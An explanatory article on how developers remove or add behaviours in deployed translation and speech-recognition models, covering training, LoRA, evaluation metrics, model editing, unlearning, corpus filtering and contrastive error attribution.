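# Deleting and Adding Behaviours in Deployed Sequence-to-Sequence Models

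## Sequence-to-sequence models and how they are trained, used and measured

A sequence-to-sequence model is a machine-learning model that maps an input sequence to an output sequence. The standard case is translation, where the model turns, for example, an English sentence into a German one. Speech recognition (audio to text) and summarisation (long text to short text) have the same form. Developers train such a model on a large collection of examples and learn much of what it does only after putting it into service. They then want to remove some behaviours, such as converting yards to metres, and add others, such as using the vocabulary of a new customer's trade.

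*Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models* (Raunak and Menezes, 2022) describes the usual practice as retraining a model to delete a behaviour and finetuning it to add one. A behaviour here is a regular relation between a kind of input and the model's output. Whether it makes sense to use different methods for deleting and adding depends on how these models produce text and how training changes them.

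### Producing text one token at a time

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the classic design, the encoder-decoder, two networks share the work. The encoder takes in the whole input at once and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time. In the transformer, the network design behind most current systems, each decoder layer has three parts, which *Towards Green AI* (2026) lays out in order. Masked self-attention draws on the output tokens so far, a second attention step draws on the encoder's vectors, and a feed-forward network processes the result. ("Attention" is a weighted average, with weights that the network computes afresh for each token.)

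At the end of each pass the decoder gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, in the simplest scheme the likeliest, appends it to the output and runs the decoder again. It stops when it picks a special end token. The probability of a whole output y for an input x is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

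Here y_t is the token at position t, and the term after it stands for all the output tokens before that position. For the input "ten yards", the correct German output is "zehn Yards". Suppose the model gives "zehn" a probability of 0.9, then "Yards" 0.6, then the end token 0.95. The whole translation has probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 0.51.

Training pushes that number up. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the same product, which turns it into a sum:

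$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

In the example, the three terms are 0.11, 0.51 and 0.05, so the loss is 0.67. If the model had given "Yards" a probability of only 0.05, the term for that token would have been 3.0. The training program computes how the loss would change with each weight (the numbers that make up the network), adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch of examples.

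Two consequences of this training matter to anyone who later wants to change the model. First, the loss measures only agreement with the training pair, so if the data pair "ten yards" with "zehn Meter", the same procedure teaches the model to produce "Meter". Second, an update made for one example changes weights that the model also uses for every other input. Training also differs from use in that the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens during training but its own earlier tokens in use, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

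### The task and the architecture

The encoder-decoder is one architecture for sequence-to-sequence tasks. A decoder-only model, the design of GPT and most other large language models, can do the same tasks without a separate encoder. The source sentence goes into the prompt ("Translate into German: ten yards") and the model continues the text. The product above still holds, with x as the earlier part of the sequence. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoders for general-purpose work, though the older design can keep an advantage where input and output are clearly separate. Starting from the Llama 3 language model, Meta's translation group built both a decoder-only translator for some 1,600 languages and an encoder-decoder that translates from 1,600 languages into 250 (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, *Omnilingual MT*, 2026).

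Translation is moving towards decoder-only models. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, attribute part of the appeal to finetuned language models needing orders of magnitude fewer translated sentence pairs than large multilingual models built for translation. Entries to the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) give a rough picture of the shift. In the table of entrants that Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) published in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 33 of 36 teams disclosed a design. Thirty used a language model, a few of them together with an encoder-decoder, and three used an encoder-decoder alone, although the paper's running text counts only one team without a language model. The University of Amsterdam's entry that year was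 a finetuned Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. Its 2026 entry, described by Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, focuses on inference instead: a language model drafts and refines several candidate translations, and language models then vote on them in pairs.

Commercial translation services use both dedicated translation networks and large language models. Yao (2026) recounts in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that the service's 2016 switch to neural networks built on sequence-to-sequence research, and that it now draws on Google's Gemini models. Google began rolling out Gemini-based text translation in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 languages. Azure Translator still defaults to neural machine translation, the industry's term for networks trained specifically to translate,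 and offers a large language model as an option (Microsoft, *REST API guide*, 2026).

Speech recognition systems still use encoders, and those that include a language model usually put an encoder before it. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems (counts as of 27 March 2026). Among the open models, 32 pair an audio encoder with an ordinary transformer decoder, 12 pair one with a pretrained language model, and 34 use faster methods that tie the text to short slices of the audio, with a few hybrids counted twice. Cohere's Transcribe, which has an ordinary decoder, leads on short English clips, but most of its closest open rivals use a language model as the decoder.

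The most widely downloaded of these systems is Whisper, an encoder-decoder for speech that OpenAI released in 2022. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, puts its large-v3 version at roughly 4.6 million downloads a month, against 568,000 for the nearest open rival. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one server can fetch the same file many times, but this is unlikely to account for an eightfold gap. Whisper is no longer the most accurate model, but it covers 99 languages under a permissive licence, while several of the more accurate models cover 25 or fewer.

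### Retraining, finetuning and LoRA

Retraining means training a new model from scratch on a changed dataset. The weights start at random values, so neither the fault nor anything that worked carries over from the old model. The English–German model that Raunak and Menezes used, small by present standards, took 48.2 million sentence pairs and 300,000 updates to train. For a translator built on another company's language model, retraining in this strict sense would mean repeating the language model's training, which very few organisations could do.

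Finetuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, often with the same loss. It takes little compute because the model has already learned most of what it needs. At WMT25, 23 submissions trained an existing base model further. Hugging Face's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* page describes that model as a copy of large-v3 with 4 decoder layers instead of 32, which OpenAI then finetuned. On the speech leaderboard, the cut raised the average English error rate from 7.44% to 7.83% and made transcription about a third faster. Finetuning always risks making the model lose earlier abilities while it learns new ones.

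LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a finetuning method that keeps the original weights frozen. Most of a transformer's weights are in large matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where the rank r is small, and the model computes with W + BA. If d and k are both 1,024 and r is 8, W has 1,048,576 entries, while B and A together have 16,384, about 1.6% as many. This mainly saves memory during training. Because BA is separate from W, a developer can also store it as a small file, distribute it alone, or remove it to recover the original model exactly. Tang and colleagues finetuned their translation model with LoRA.

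### Measuring the output

BLEU, the oldest translation score still in common use, counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that a translation shares with a human reference. For example, if the source is "The house is ten yards away" and the reference is "Das Haus steht zehn Yards entfernt", a model that writes "Meter" for "Yards" gets 5 of 6 single words right, 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 four-word runs. BLEU takes the geometric mean of those fractions (and lowers it if the output is too short), which gives about 54 out of 100. The reordered sentence "Zehn Yards entfernt steht das Haus" is good German and gives the right distance, but it shares no four-word run with the reference, so the plain formula gives it zero. In practice, evaluators pool the counts over a whole test set, which reduces this problem, but the score still depends on matching runs of words. Alastruey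 and colleagues state that BLEU fails to capture whether the meaning came across.

COMET replaces the counting with a neural network trained to predict the scores that human judges would give. The standard version takes the source, the translation and a reference; others do without the reference. COMET can give the reordered sentence a high score because it compares representations of meaning rather than strings of words. It also makes errors, and these are harder to work out by hand. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on a family of translation language models, reproduces a WMT26 comparison of how well metrics agree with human judges. A 2022 version of COMET scored 0.736, a variant of BLEU scored 0.725, and the best language models acting as judges reached about 0.83. But the automatic ranking at WMT25, which combined two such judges with three trained metrics, placed one system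 first in all but one language pair, and human evaluators ranked that system considerably lower.

The usual measure for speech recognition is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "thank you" and the model writes "thank you for watching", it has added two words to a two-word transcript, so the rate is 100%. Two more added words would make it 200%. Character error rate is the same calculation with characters, which suits languages such as Thai and Japanese that don't put spaces between words. Neither rate is defined for a silent recording, because the correct transcript is empty, so testers count the silent clips on which the model writes anything.

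Evaluators also clean up the text before scoring it. On the speech leaderboard, Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation, capitalisation and filler words. This makes comparisons between models fair, but a developer who has taught a model to punctuate will not see the change in its score.

A larger difficulty is that all of these are averages, so rare failures barely change them. Tang and colleagues ran a strong translation model over about half a million English news sentences per target language and counted hallucinations, outputs with no basis in the input. The rate was 0.01% into German and 0.46% into Chinese. At those rates, a test set of 2,000 sentences would most likely contain no hallucinations in German and about nine in Chinese. Even if all nine scored zero on a 100-point scale, the average would fall by less than half a point.

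An average error rate can also hide failures in languages the test doesn't cover. Zolkepli tested a Whisper model that a Malaysian group had finetuned on Malay. Its word error rate on a standard English test was 3.5%, the same as large-v3's. But across 58 languages, its character error rate on the typical language was 1.05, compared with 0.075 for large-v3.

### How errors surface, and who can act on them

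Given such measures, it is unsurprising that Raunak and Menezes describe faults as being discovered after training, through use or behavioural testing. Use exposes a model to many inputs, including unusual ones. After Tencent's second-generation translator went into production, the team examined its output on 5,000 samples of real-world text and found that 56.0% of the translations had at least one accuracy problem and 21.2% omitted or added something. The inputs were messier than those of a benchmark, and the team was looking for individual errors rather than an overall score.

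In behavioural testing, a tester picks one behaviour, gathers or writes inputs that should trigger it, and checks each output for that behaviour alone, such as whether every quantity in yards stays in yards. Raunak and Menezes used an automatic detector for physical units to find their own example, in which the model translated the "10 yards" in "I live 10 yards away from here" as "10 Meter". Such a test finds a rare error efficiently, but only if somebody has thought of the error beforehand. User reports can reveal errors nobody anticipated, but they arrive late and depend on readers who can tell that the translation is wrong, which people who need a translation often can't.

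The methods available to the person with the complaint depend on what they have access to. A company that trained its own model has the weights and the training data, so it can use any method, from retraining on corrected data to editing a single matrix. A firm that has downloaded Whisper has the weights but not the training audio. It can finetune the model, attach a LoRA or edit the weights, but it can't remove a bad recording from the training set and retrain. It can also put filters around the model, although Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models at scale, exposes none of Whisper's own thresholds for rejecting a doubtful transcript.

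A customer of a translation service has no access to the model's weights or training data. Azure Translator lets customers choose between the standard model and a language model, and offers some adaptive customisation (Microsoft, 2026). Otherwise, the customer can correct outputs, report errors and wait for a fix, or change supplier. The vendor also sets the schedule for updates. Microsoft tells customers to run production quality checks before switching to the June 2026 version of the interface, which added the choice of model, and to keep live traffic on versions they have fully tested.

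## What it means to delete or add a behaviour

People who complain to a developer with access to a model's weights usually want the model to stop or start doing something. Raunak and Menezes call these behaviour deletion requests and behaviour addition requests. They say developers usually handle deletions by retraining and additions by finetuning. In both methods, the developer changes the training examples, and training then changes the weights.

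This account of practice is one sentence in their abstract, with no survey or citation to support it. The two work on translation at Microsoft, so it probably reflects what they saw there. The earlier *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) gives a somewhat different account, naming two common workarounds for a model's mistakes. Practitioners either retrain from scratch on the original data plus examples that account for the mistake, or keep a lookup table that overrides the model on known problem inputs. The table corrects mistakes without changing the training data or retraining the model, but it stops working as soon as a user rephrases the sentence. Retraining, as the paper describes it, removes a fault by adding examples.

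Outsiders can seldom check how a company fixed a fault, because companies don't have to explain. In July 2025 the Indian politician Siddaramaiah posted a tribute in Kannada to an actress who had died, and Meta's translation tool turned it into an announcement of his own death, as Orie reported in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death*. PTI's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025) quotes Meta as saying only that it had "fixed an issue". Meta could have retrained the model, finetuned it or added a line to a lookup table.

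### Four kinds of fault

Raunak and Menezes chose four faults in an English–German translator as test cases.

The first is a hallucination on a single input, in which the output loops. *SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) illustrates hallucination with "Hello" translated as "Hola ha ha ha ha".

The next example is a memorised output. The training data paired "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" with "Warum in Peru studieren?", which leaves out the courses, and the model learned to reproduce that translation exactly. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, count a training pair as memorised if the model gives its exact translation after reading no more than three-quarters of the source. Of about 208,000 pairs they tested, 520 met this definition. The model makes the same omission on similar inputs, dropping "University Courses", "Short Courses" and "Summer Courses" from the German.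 But when the source is "You study in Peru? Spanish Courses", the translation includes "Spanischkurse". Across the memorised pairs, changing a word near the end of the source left the memorised output intact about half the time, but changing the first word did so only 8% of the time.

A model can also learn an error from bad data. The authors call this data poisoning, although that term usually suggests sabotage. In their example, the model translates "(DE) Obama Won." as "Obama gewann." and drops the tag. This type of error is rare, so they found the example by reading training outputs.

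The last is "yards" translated as "Meter". The full output was "Ich möchte 10 Meter von hier leben", which also turns "I live" into "I would like to live", so fixing only the unit would still leave a bad translation. Ten yards is about nine metres, so a reader might never notice the error. The same kind of error can matter more, as when Google's translation service in 2021 translated advice to stay "6 feet apart" as "6 Meter", more than three times the distance.

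Raunak and Menezes treat the hallucination as an isolated fault and test a fix on that one input. For the Peru sentence, the dropped tag and "yards", they treat each fault as a pattern and write ten inputs by hand that trigger it. According to Raunak, Post and Menezes, a given mistranslation may appear once in a million sentences, and a new version of the model may make the same type of error in different sentences. An apparently isolated loop could therefore be the only known case of a wider tendency, which a fix for that one input would leave in place.

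### The argument from a single instance

Raunak and Menezes want to change a model's weights directly instead of retraining or finetuning it. They argue that data-based methods don't suit requests to fix faults found after training. Such a fault comes to light as a single instance, one input with its wrong output, and developers cannot readily design a data-based fix from an arbitrary instance. The fix must also use a very small fraction of the resources that retraining needs, while preserving as much of the model's other behaviour as possible.

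The premise about single instances fits user complaints well, such as the Siddaramaiah post. It fits behavioural testing less well, since a tester who looks for one kind of error will often find several. The paper's own procedure also uses more than one instance, since it requires a second sentence in which the model translates the same words correctly. Anyone who can write ten test inputs for a fault can usually write their correct translations too.

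Repeating 300,000 training updates takes too much compute to be worthwhile for one mistranslated unit, but a developer can save up complaints and fix hundreds in one scheduled retraining. Finetuning takes little compute, so the only argument against it is the lack of data.

That is the weakest premise, because a developer can train on the one corrected example. Sinitsin and colleagues tried this on a German–English translator, adjusting only the last decoder layer until the desired translation became more probable than the alternatives. It worked every time, in 2.35 steps on average, but each correction lowered the BLEU score by 0.76 points on average. Preparing the model for such corrections during its original training reduced this drop to as little as 0.17. The test was fairly easy because they drew the "corrections" from the model's own range of outputs, and a human translator's correction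 might require a larger change to the model. Still, one example was enough to make the correction, and the difficulty is the damage to other translations.

A developer can also turn one instance into many. Earlier in 2022, Raunak, Post and Menezes built the detector that later found the "yards" error. It uses a table of acceptable translations, such as "Fuß" or "Füße" for "feet", and flags an output that contains none of them. Only 72 of every 100 cases flagged by the first version were real errors, because it also flagged idioms like "missed by a mile". Requiring a number before the unit raised this to 94, and corrections to the table raised it to 100. The same table can be used to generate training data. A program can take a correctly translated sentence about teeth "43 mm long" and swap the unit on both sides to produce a correct pair about teeth "43 feet long". Swapping units only in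 the source sentences produced 204,029 new test inputs, and the researchers' model mistranslated the unit in 4,503.

This answers the argument for "yards" but not for every fault. Swapping needs a word with a fixed counterpart in the other language, so it can't restore text that the model drops. The authors also have detectors for dropped content and hallucinations, but these don't supply a good output to replace the bad one. Someone must also recognise the general error in the particular case and take the time to write rules for it. The premise therefore holds best for a strange output that nobody can explain. "Yards" is a poor example of that, and it is also the fault on which the authors' direct edit did worst.

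### Requests that delete and add at once

Correcting the translation of "yards" removes one output and puts another in its place. The token probabilities add up to one, so any probability "Meter" loses must go to other tokens. Suppose that after "zehn" the model gives "Meter" 0.60, "Fuß" 0.25, "Yards" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. If training only pushes "Meter" to nearly zero and keeps the other tokens' proportions the same, "Fuß" rises to about 0.63 and ten yards become ten feet, a larger error than ten metres. The developer also has to train the model to produce "Yards". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes a real effect of this kind, in which some methods that suppress a language model's answer shift the probability to paraphrases of the same answer.

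Adding a behaviour can also delete another. A customer who wants German letters to use the formal "Sie" is also asking the model to stop using "du" in them.

Stopping a speech recogniser from writing sentences over silence means adding a behaviour as well as deleting one, because the model must output nothing when nobody is speaking and still transcribe real speech. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% of 42 recordings of an empty room, while a Malay finetune whose training data included non-speech audio did so on 16.7%. However, the finetune recovered only 41.1% of phrases that someone had spoken, against 69.8% for OpenAI's base model, and returned nothing for 58.0% of clips with repeated speech. Zolkepli writes that training on non-speech alone "teaches suppression without teaching discrimination", and proposes adding recordings in which people do say the phrases that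 the model tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching".

Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, found the same trade-off when they changed only the end token's score instead of retraining the whole model. The small version of Whisper wrote words for 96.2% of their 630 clips without speech. Adding a constant to the end token's score cut this to 24.3%, but left 7.4% of 430 speech clips with an empty transcript. Training the weights that produce that score cut it to 0.2%, but left 67.7% of the speech clips with an empty transcript. In translation models, raising the end token's score can cut legitimate translations short. Yet a simple classifier that read Whisper's internal state after the first decoder layer separated speech from non-speech perfectly on these clips. The information is therefore already in the model, and the missing behaviour is using it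 to stop.

A narrow enough change may delete a behaviour without other damage. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting hallucinations on non-speech audio by over 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. The method finetunes only the attention heads that contribute most to hallucinations, using audio paired with blank transcripts. This suggests that training only on silence doesn't have to harm speech recognition. However, average accuracy might not reveal the harm Zolkepli found, because short phrases spoken alone make up little of an ordinary speech test.

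The behaviour doesn't determine whether a request is a deletion or an addition, and the developer's evidence is a better guide to the method. A complaint usually comes with a wrong output and little else, while a request for new vocabulary tends to come with a glossary or past translations, which are already most of a finetuning set. That would explain why practice looked as it did to Raunak and Menezes. But if the developer finds the Peru pair in the training data, retraining without it becomes an option, and a table of units makes it possible to finetune away the "yards" error. The case for changing the weights directly is strongest for an unexplained loop on one input, because the developer has neither a training example to remove nor a set of corrections.

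### Removing a behaviour and removing the influence of data

"Deletion" has another meaning in machine unlearning, where it refers to a request to delete a training example ("delete point x_j", in the notation of *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026)), often because a person has asked a company to erase their data. The ideal response is a model retrained on the remaining data, which may show no visible change in behaviour.

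Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different goals. Let D be the training data, A the training procedure and S the examples that the developer wants gone. Their names for the two goals, and the model that each aims to match, are:

$$\text{untraining: } A(D \setminus S) \qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

S^full contains every training example of the behaviour that S represents, including those nobody has found. For example, in a dataset of shapes, S might contain two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three still gets the circles right, because plenty of other circles remain, but it fails on the star, which had few others like it. Unlearning the behaviour would make the model fail on every circle and every star.

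How far removing one example changes the model depends on how strongly the model memorised it. Triantafillou and colleagues use a score from earlier work by Feldman:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

This is the probability that a model trained with example i gives that example's output, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. Suppose models trained with the Peru pair drop the courses 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 5% of the time. The score is 0.90, and untraining that pair would nearly eliminate the fault. Now suppose 500 pairs in the data turn yards into "Meter". Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and the same might be true of removing the 50 that a developer found. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods built for untraining failed badly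 when the developer had found only part of the corrupted data.

Even complete removal doesn't guarantee the right output. If all 500 bad pairs are removed and few good ones remain, the model has few examples from which to learn "Yards". Users who complain generally want the bad output replaced, which is the aim of model editing, where developers make small, targeted changes to what a model outputs. Triantafillou and colleagues also note that their definition of unlearning needs a well-defined set S^full, and a general ability may have no such set.

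Researchers have not settled on terms for these changes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would keep "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified dataset, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. For changes that follow from a policy about outputs, they prefer words such as suppression, editing or alignment. Their main worry is that a model can pass a test of unlearning while the data still influences it. For example, a company that must remove unauthorised mathematics data from a model might train it to refuse the questions in that dataset. The model would pass a test on those questions, yet it may still solve similar problems because it was trained on the data. Paraphrased prompts or a little further finetuning can also bring back content that seemed to be gone. Leftover influence matters to a person who needs "yards" translated correctly only if the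 error returns, but a person with a legal right to erasure has a complaint even if every output looks fine.

### Tests of a successful change

Research on model editing provides three tests that apply to any method, including retraining. In these tests, f₀ is the old model, f₁ is the new one, x* is the input in the complaint, and y* is the output the developer wants.

Efficacy means that f₁(x*) = y*, so "I live 10 yards away from here" now yields "Yards". Some papers call this reliability, according to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023). Generalisation means that the new model is also right on similar inputs, such as "The shop is 30 yards down the road". *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) calls these inputs the equivalence neighbourhood of x*. Locality means that f₁(x) = f₀(x) for unrelated inputs. The time and memory the change requires also matter.

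*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term "editing scope" for the inputs an edit should affect, and the developer has to decide where the boundary lies between similar inputs and unrelated ones. "Several yards away" can reasonably become "mehrere Meter entfernt", since the phrase doesn't give an exact distance. Even the main rule against converting units is a choice. Translation models can learn from their data to turn "10 miles" into "16 km", and some customers would welcome it, but Raunak, Post and Menezes count it as an error because they don't trust a translation model to do arithmetic consistently.

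Raunak and Menezes report efficacy as the share of their ten handwritten inputs for which the model gives the right output, which combines efficacy with generalisation. The column headed "Generalization" in their results actually gives BLEU on a standard test set, which is a rough measure of locality because gains and losses cancel. An update that repairs fifty sentences and spoils fifty others can leave the score unchanged. Sinitsin and colleagues define locality for image classifiers more strictly, as the share of control inputs on which the prediction changes. This measure works less well for translation, where a changed sentence may be as good as the old one, so someone has to judge which changes are for the worse.

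## Deleting a behaviour by correcting the training data and retraining

Training pushes a model towards whatever its examples contain, so if bad examples taught it a fault, a new model trained without them should lack that fault. The developer first collects bad outputs and traces them to training examples. After removing or correcting those examples, the developer trains a new model and tests it. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, define the goal formally. A and D are again the training procedure and the training data, and x_i are the inputs on which the current model gives a wrong output instead of the correct y_i. The developer looks for a set U of training examples such that

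$$f_U = A(D \setminus U) \quad\text{and}\quad f_U(x_i) = y_i$$

The second condition asks for more than deletion, since the remaining data must still teach the right output.

The hardest step is tracing a behaviour to the training pairs that cause it. The sure way to learn what one pair does is to retrain the model without it, but testing every pair this way would take 48.2 million training runs for a translator trained on 48.2 million pairs. Developers need faster methods, and translation researchers first tried to infer the cause from the form of the error.

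### What an error reveals about the data

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) introduced faults into a small German–English corpus to see what each would cause. They started with 160,000 good sentence pairs and added about 21,000 in which the translation had nothing to do with the source. They arranged these bad pairs in four different ways, trained a model on each version, and examined its translations of 21 sentences.

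| Bad pairs added | BLEU on the ordinary test set | Translations of the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| Every source and every translation different | 33.75 | 7 hallucinations |
| 21 translations, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from the training data |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different translations | 34.03 | 16 looping outputs |
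| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | All 21 wrong translations reproduced exactly |

BLEU barely changed, rising slightly with three of the four kinds of noise, but the hallucinations differed by cause. A looping output suggests that the corpus pairs one source with many translations, while a fluent but irrelevant sentence suggests that it pairs one translation with many sources. In the second case, the developer can search the corpus for the exact sentence. In the last two rows, the test sentences were among the corrupted sources, so those models had seen them during training.

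A real case fits the second pattern. In January 2021, Raunak, Post and Menezes found that Microsoft's public translator turned "Downtown L. A." and several other fragments ending in a full stop into "== Weblinks ==== Einzelnachweise ==". German Wikipedia articles end with sections under those two headings, so the likely cause is Wikipedia text that software had paired with the wrong English sentences.

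The rule is less reliable as a diagnosis than the table suggests. The noise made up about 12% of the corpus, and when the researchers trained models in the other direction, from English to German, only 10 of the 21 sentences looped and only 2 came out as copies. The experiment also started with the noise and looked for loops, so it showed that this noise can produce loops, but not how many loops in deployed systems have some other cause.

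Bad pairs can also spread into data that the developer generates. In backtranslation, a model creates extra training pairs by translating text from the target language back into the source language. When Raunak and colleagues did this with a million English sentences, they detected about 7,300 probable hallucinations from the model whose corpus had repeated translations, and 12 from the model trained on repeated wrong pairs. Cleaning only the original corpus can therefore leave thousands of errors in the generated data, so the developer also needs to regenerate that data with a clean model.

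### Memorised pairs

The memorisation test from *Finding Memo*, which identified the Peru pair, can trace a fault to a single training pair. It takes a few translations per pair, whereas Feldman's memorisation score takes many training runs. Raunak and Menezes found that, among pairs that occurred once in the corpus, the memorised ones had clearly worse translations, averaging 32.8 on a reference-free version of COMET against 42.9 for the whole sample. They found no such gap among pairs that occurred twice, so a memorised pair is not necessarily bad. The model had memorised 0.32% of the pairs that occurred twice, against 0.17% of those that occurred once, so removing duplicates is a sensible precaution.

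The developer can correct a memorised pair instead of deleting it, and the model can often supply the correction. The test model had learned to translate "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" as "Viktor Emanuel II.", which omits "of Italy". When the source began with an exclamation mark, the model produced "! Viktor Emanuel II von Italien", and a program can strip the mark. Adding the mark produced a new translation for 339 of the 520 memorised pairs, and their average quality score rose from 54.6 to 84.0. Raunak and Menezes used the new translations for finetuning but did not test whether retraining on a corrected corpus works as well.

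Deleting memorised pairs can do harm when the pairs are correct. One of the pairs that the 2021 models memorised most strongly was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam." with the translation "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble.", which is a good translation of an unusual sentence. Memorised pairs do cause trouble. When Raunak and colleagues put a common word at the front of the source, 51 of the 100 most memorised pairs produced a hallucination, compared with 1 of 100 random pairs. (With a cruder measure of memorisation, the figures were 8 and 4.) But if a model has seen only one sentence of this kind, deleting it would leave the model with even less to learn from. The researchers suggest adding similar examples instead, to make the sentence less unusual.

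### Filtering the whole corpus

Developers can also filter the corpus for a known type of error without tracing individual outputs. Raunak, Post and Menezes compared three English–German models. They trained the first on all 48.2 million sentence pairs. They trained the second on the pairs that passed a standard filter from a leading system of the time, which removes pairs that are too long, differ too much in length or are in the wrong language. For the third, they kept the language check but replaced the length checks with their own error detectors, removing any pair the detectors flagged. They then ran the detectors on each model's translations of a million new sentences.

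| | Unfiltered | Standard filter | Detector filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 48.2 million | 36.9 million | 41.7 million |
| BLEU | 32.4 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Hallucinations | 37 | 0 | 8 |
| Dropped content | 742 | 309 | 365 |
| Wrong numbers | 1,000 | 503 | 429 |
| Wrong physical units | 141 | 151 | 126 |

Filtering nearly eliminated hallucinations and halved both number errors and omissions. The standard filter removed every detected hallucination but lowered BLEU by a point, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have rejected it.

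Errors in physical units hardly changed. Counts of this size vary by about a dozen through chance, so the differences between 126, 141 and 151 mean little. The detector filter had removed the training pairs with units it recognised as wrong, but the model still wrote "Meter" for "yards", probably because too few correct examples of the rarer units remained. When the researchers finetuned the standard model on a mixture that included 10,000 generated pairs with correct units, the errors in 100,000 sentences fell from 19 to 4, so the lack of correct examples mattered more for this fault than the incorrect ones did.

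A general quality score is a poor substitute for a specific detector. The researchers used a reference-free COMET model to rank the unfiltered model's million translations by estimated quality, and checked where 100 translations with confirmed unit errors fell. Only 3 of the 100 were in the lowest-scoring tenth, where about 10 would be expected by chance. Filtering a corpus with such a score would probably leave most of its unit errors in place.

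### Faults that clean data won't fix

The training objective can cause a fault even when every pair is correct. During training, the decoder never has to recover from its own mistakes, a problem called exposure bias. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) treats exposure bias and data noise as competing explanations for hallucinations, and cites evidence that changing the training method to address exposure bias makes hallucinations less frequent. Retraining on cleaner data with the old objective would not address exposure bias.

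The decoding method, the rule by which the software picks each token, is another possible cause. Suppose a model gives "Yards" a probability of 0.7 and "Meter" 0.2. Software that always picks the most likely token writes "Yards" every time, while software that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities writes "Meter" one time in five. Changing this setting takes very little work, so it makes sense to check it before correcting the data.

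Sometimes a search of the training data finds nothing to remove. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 50 summaries by OLMo 7B, a language model with public training data. In 46% of its hallucination errors, the model added information from outside the article. For each added fact that could in principle have a source, the researchers read ten relevant training documents and found no support for it. Ten documents are a small part of the corpus, so a source may exist, but a developer would still have had nothing to delete. Tracing worked better for computer code, where a considerable proportion of the software package names that models made up appeared in the training data.

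### Contrastive Error Attribution

Rules and detectors need a fault that somebody can describe. Data attribution is a more general approach, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. Its best-known tool, the influence function, approximates the effect of removing an example z on the loss for an output z′:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would change with each weight. If z and z′ have similar gradients, learning z also makes z′ more likely. The matrix H corrects for the curvature of the loss. It is too large to compute for a modern model, so practical methods approximate it. TracIn, a popular alternative, leaves H out and sums the dot products of the two gradients at several points during training.

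For a text generator, this measures the wrong thing. An example can make a hallucinated summary more likely simply because it is about the same subject, in which case it probably makes the correct summary more likely too. Ladhak and colleagues therefore look for examples that favour the wrong output over the right one. Their method, Contrastive Error Attribution, starts from a few bad outputs, each of which a person has edited just enough to make it correct. It makes two copies of the model and trains one for a few steps on the corrected outputs and the other on the bad ones. The score of a training example (x′, y′) is the difference between its losses under the two copies:

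$$S(x', y') = L(x', y';\, \theta_{\text{corrected}}) - L(x', y';\, \theta_{\text{bad}})$$

Suppose a training summary has a loss of 2.6 under the corrected copy and 1.9 under the bad copy. Its score is the difference, 0.7. Correcting the errors made this summary harder to predict, so the summary probably helped cause them. An example unrelated to the fault should score near zero. Individual scores are noisy, so the method then trains a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and uses it to pick out bad examples in the rest of the data.

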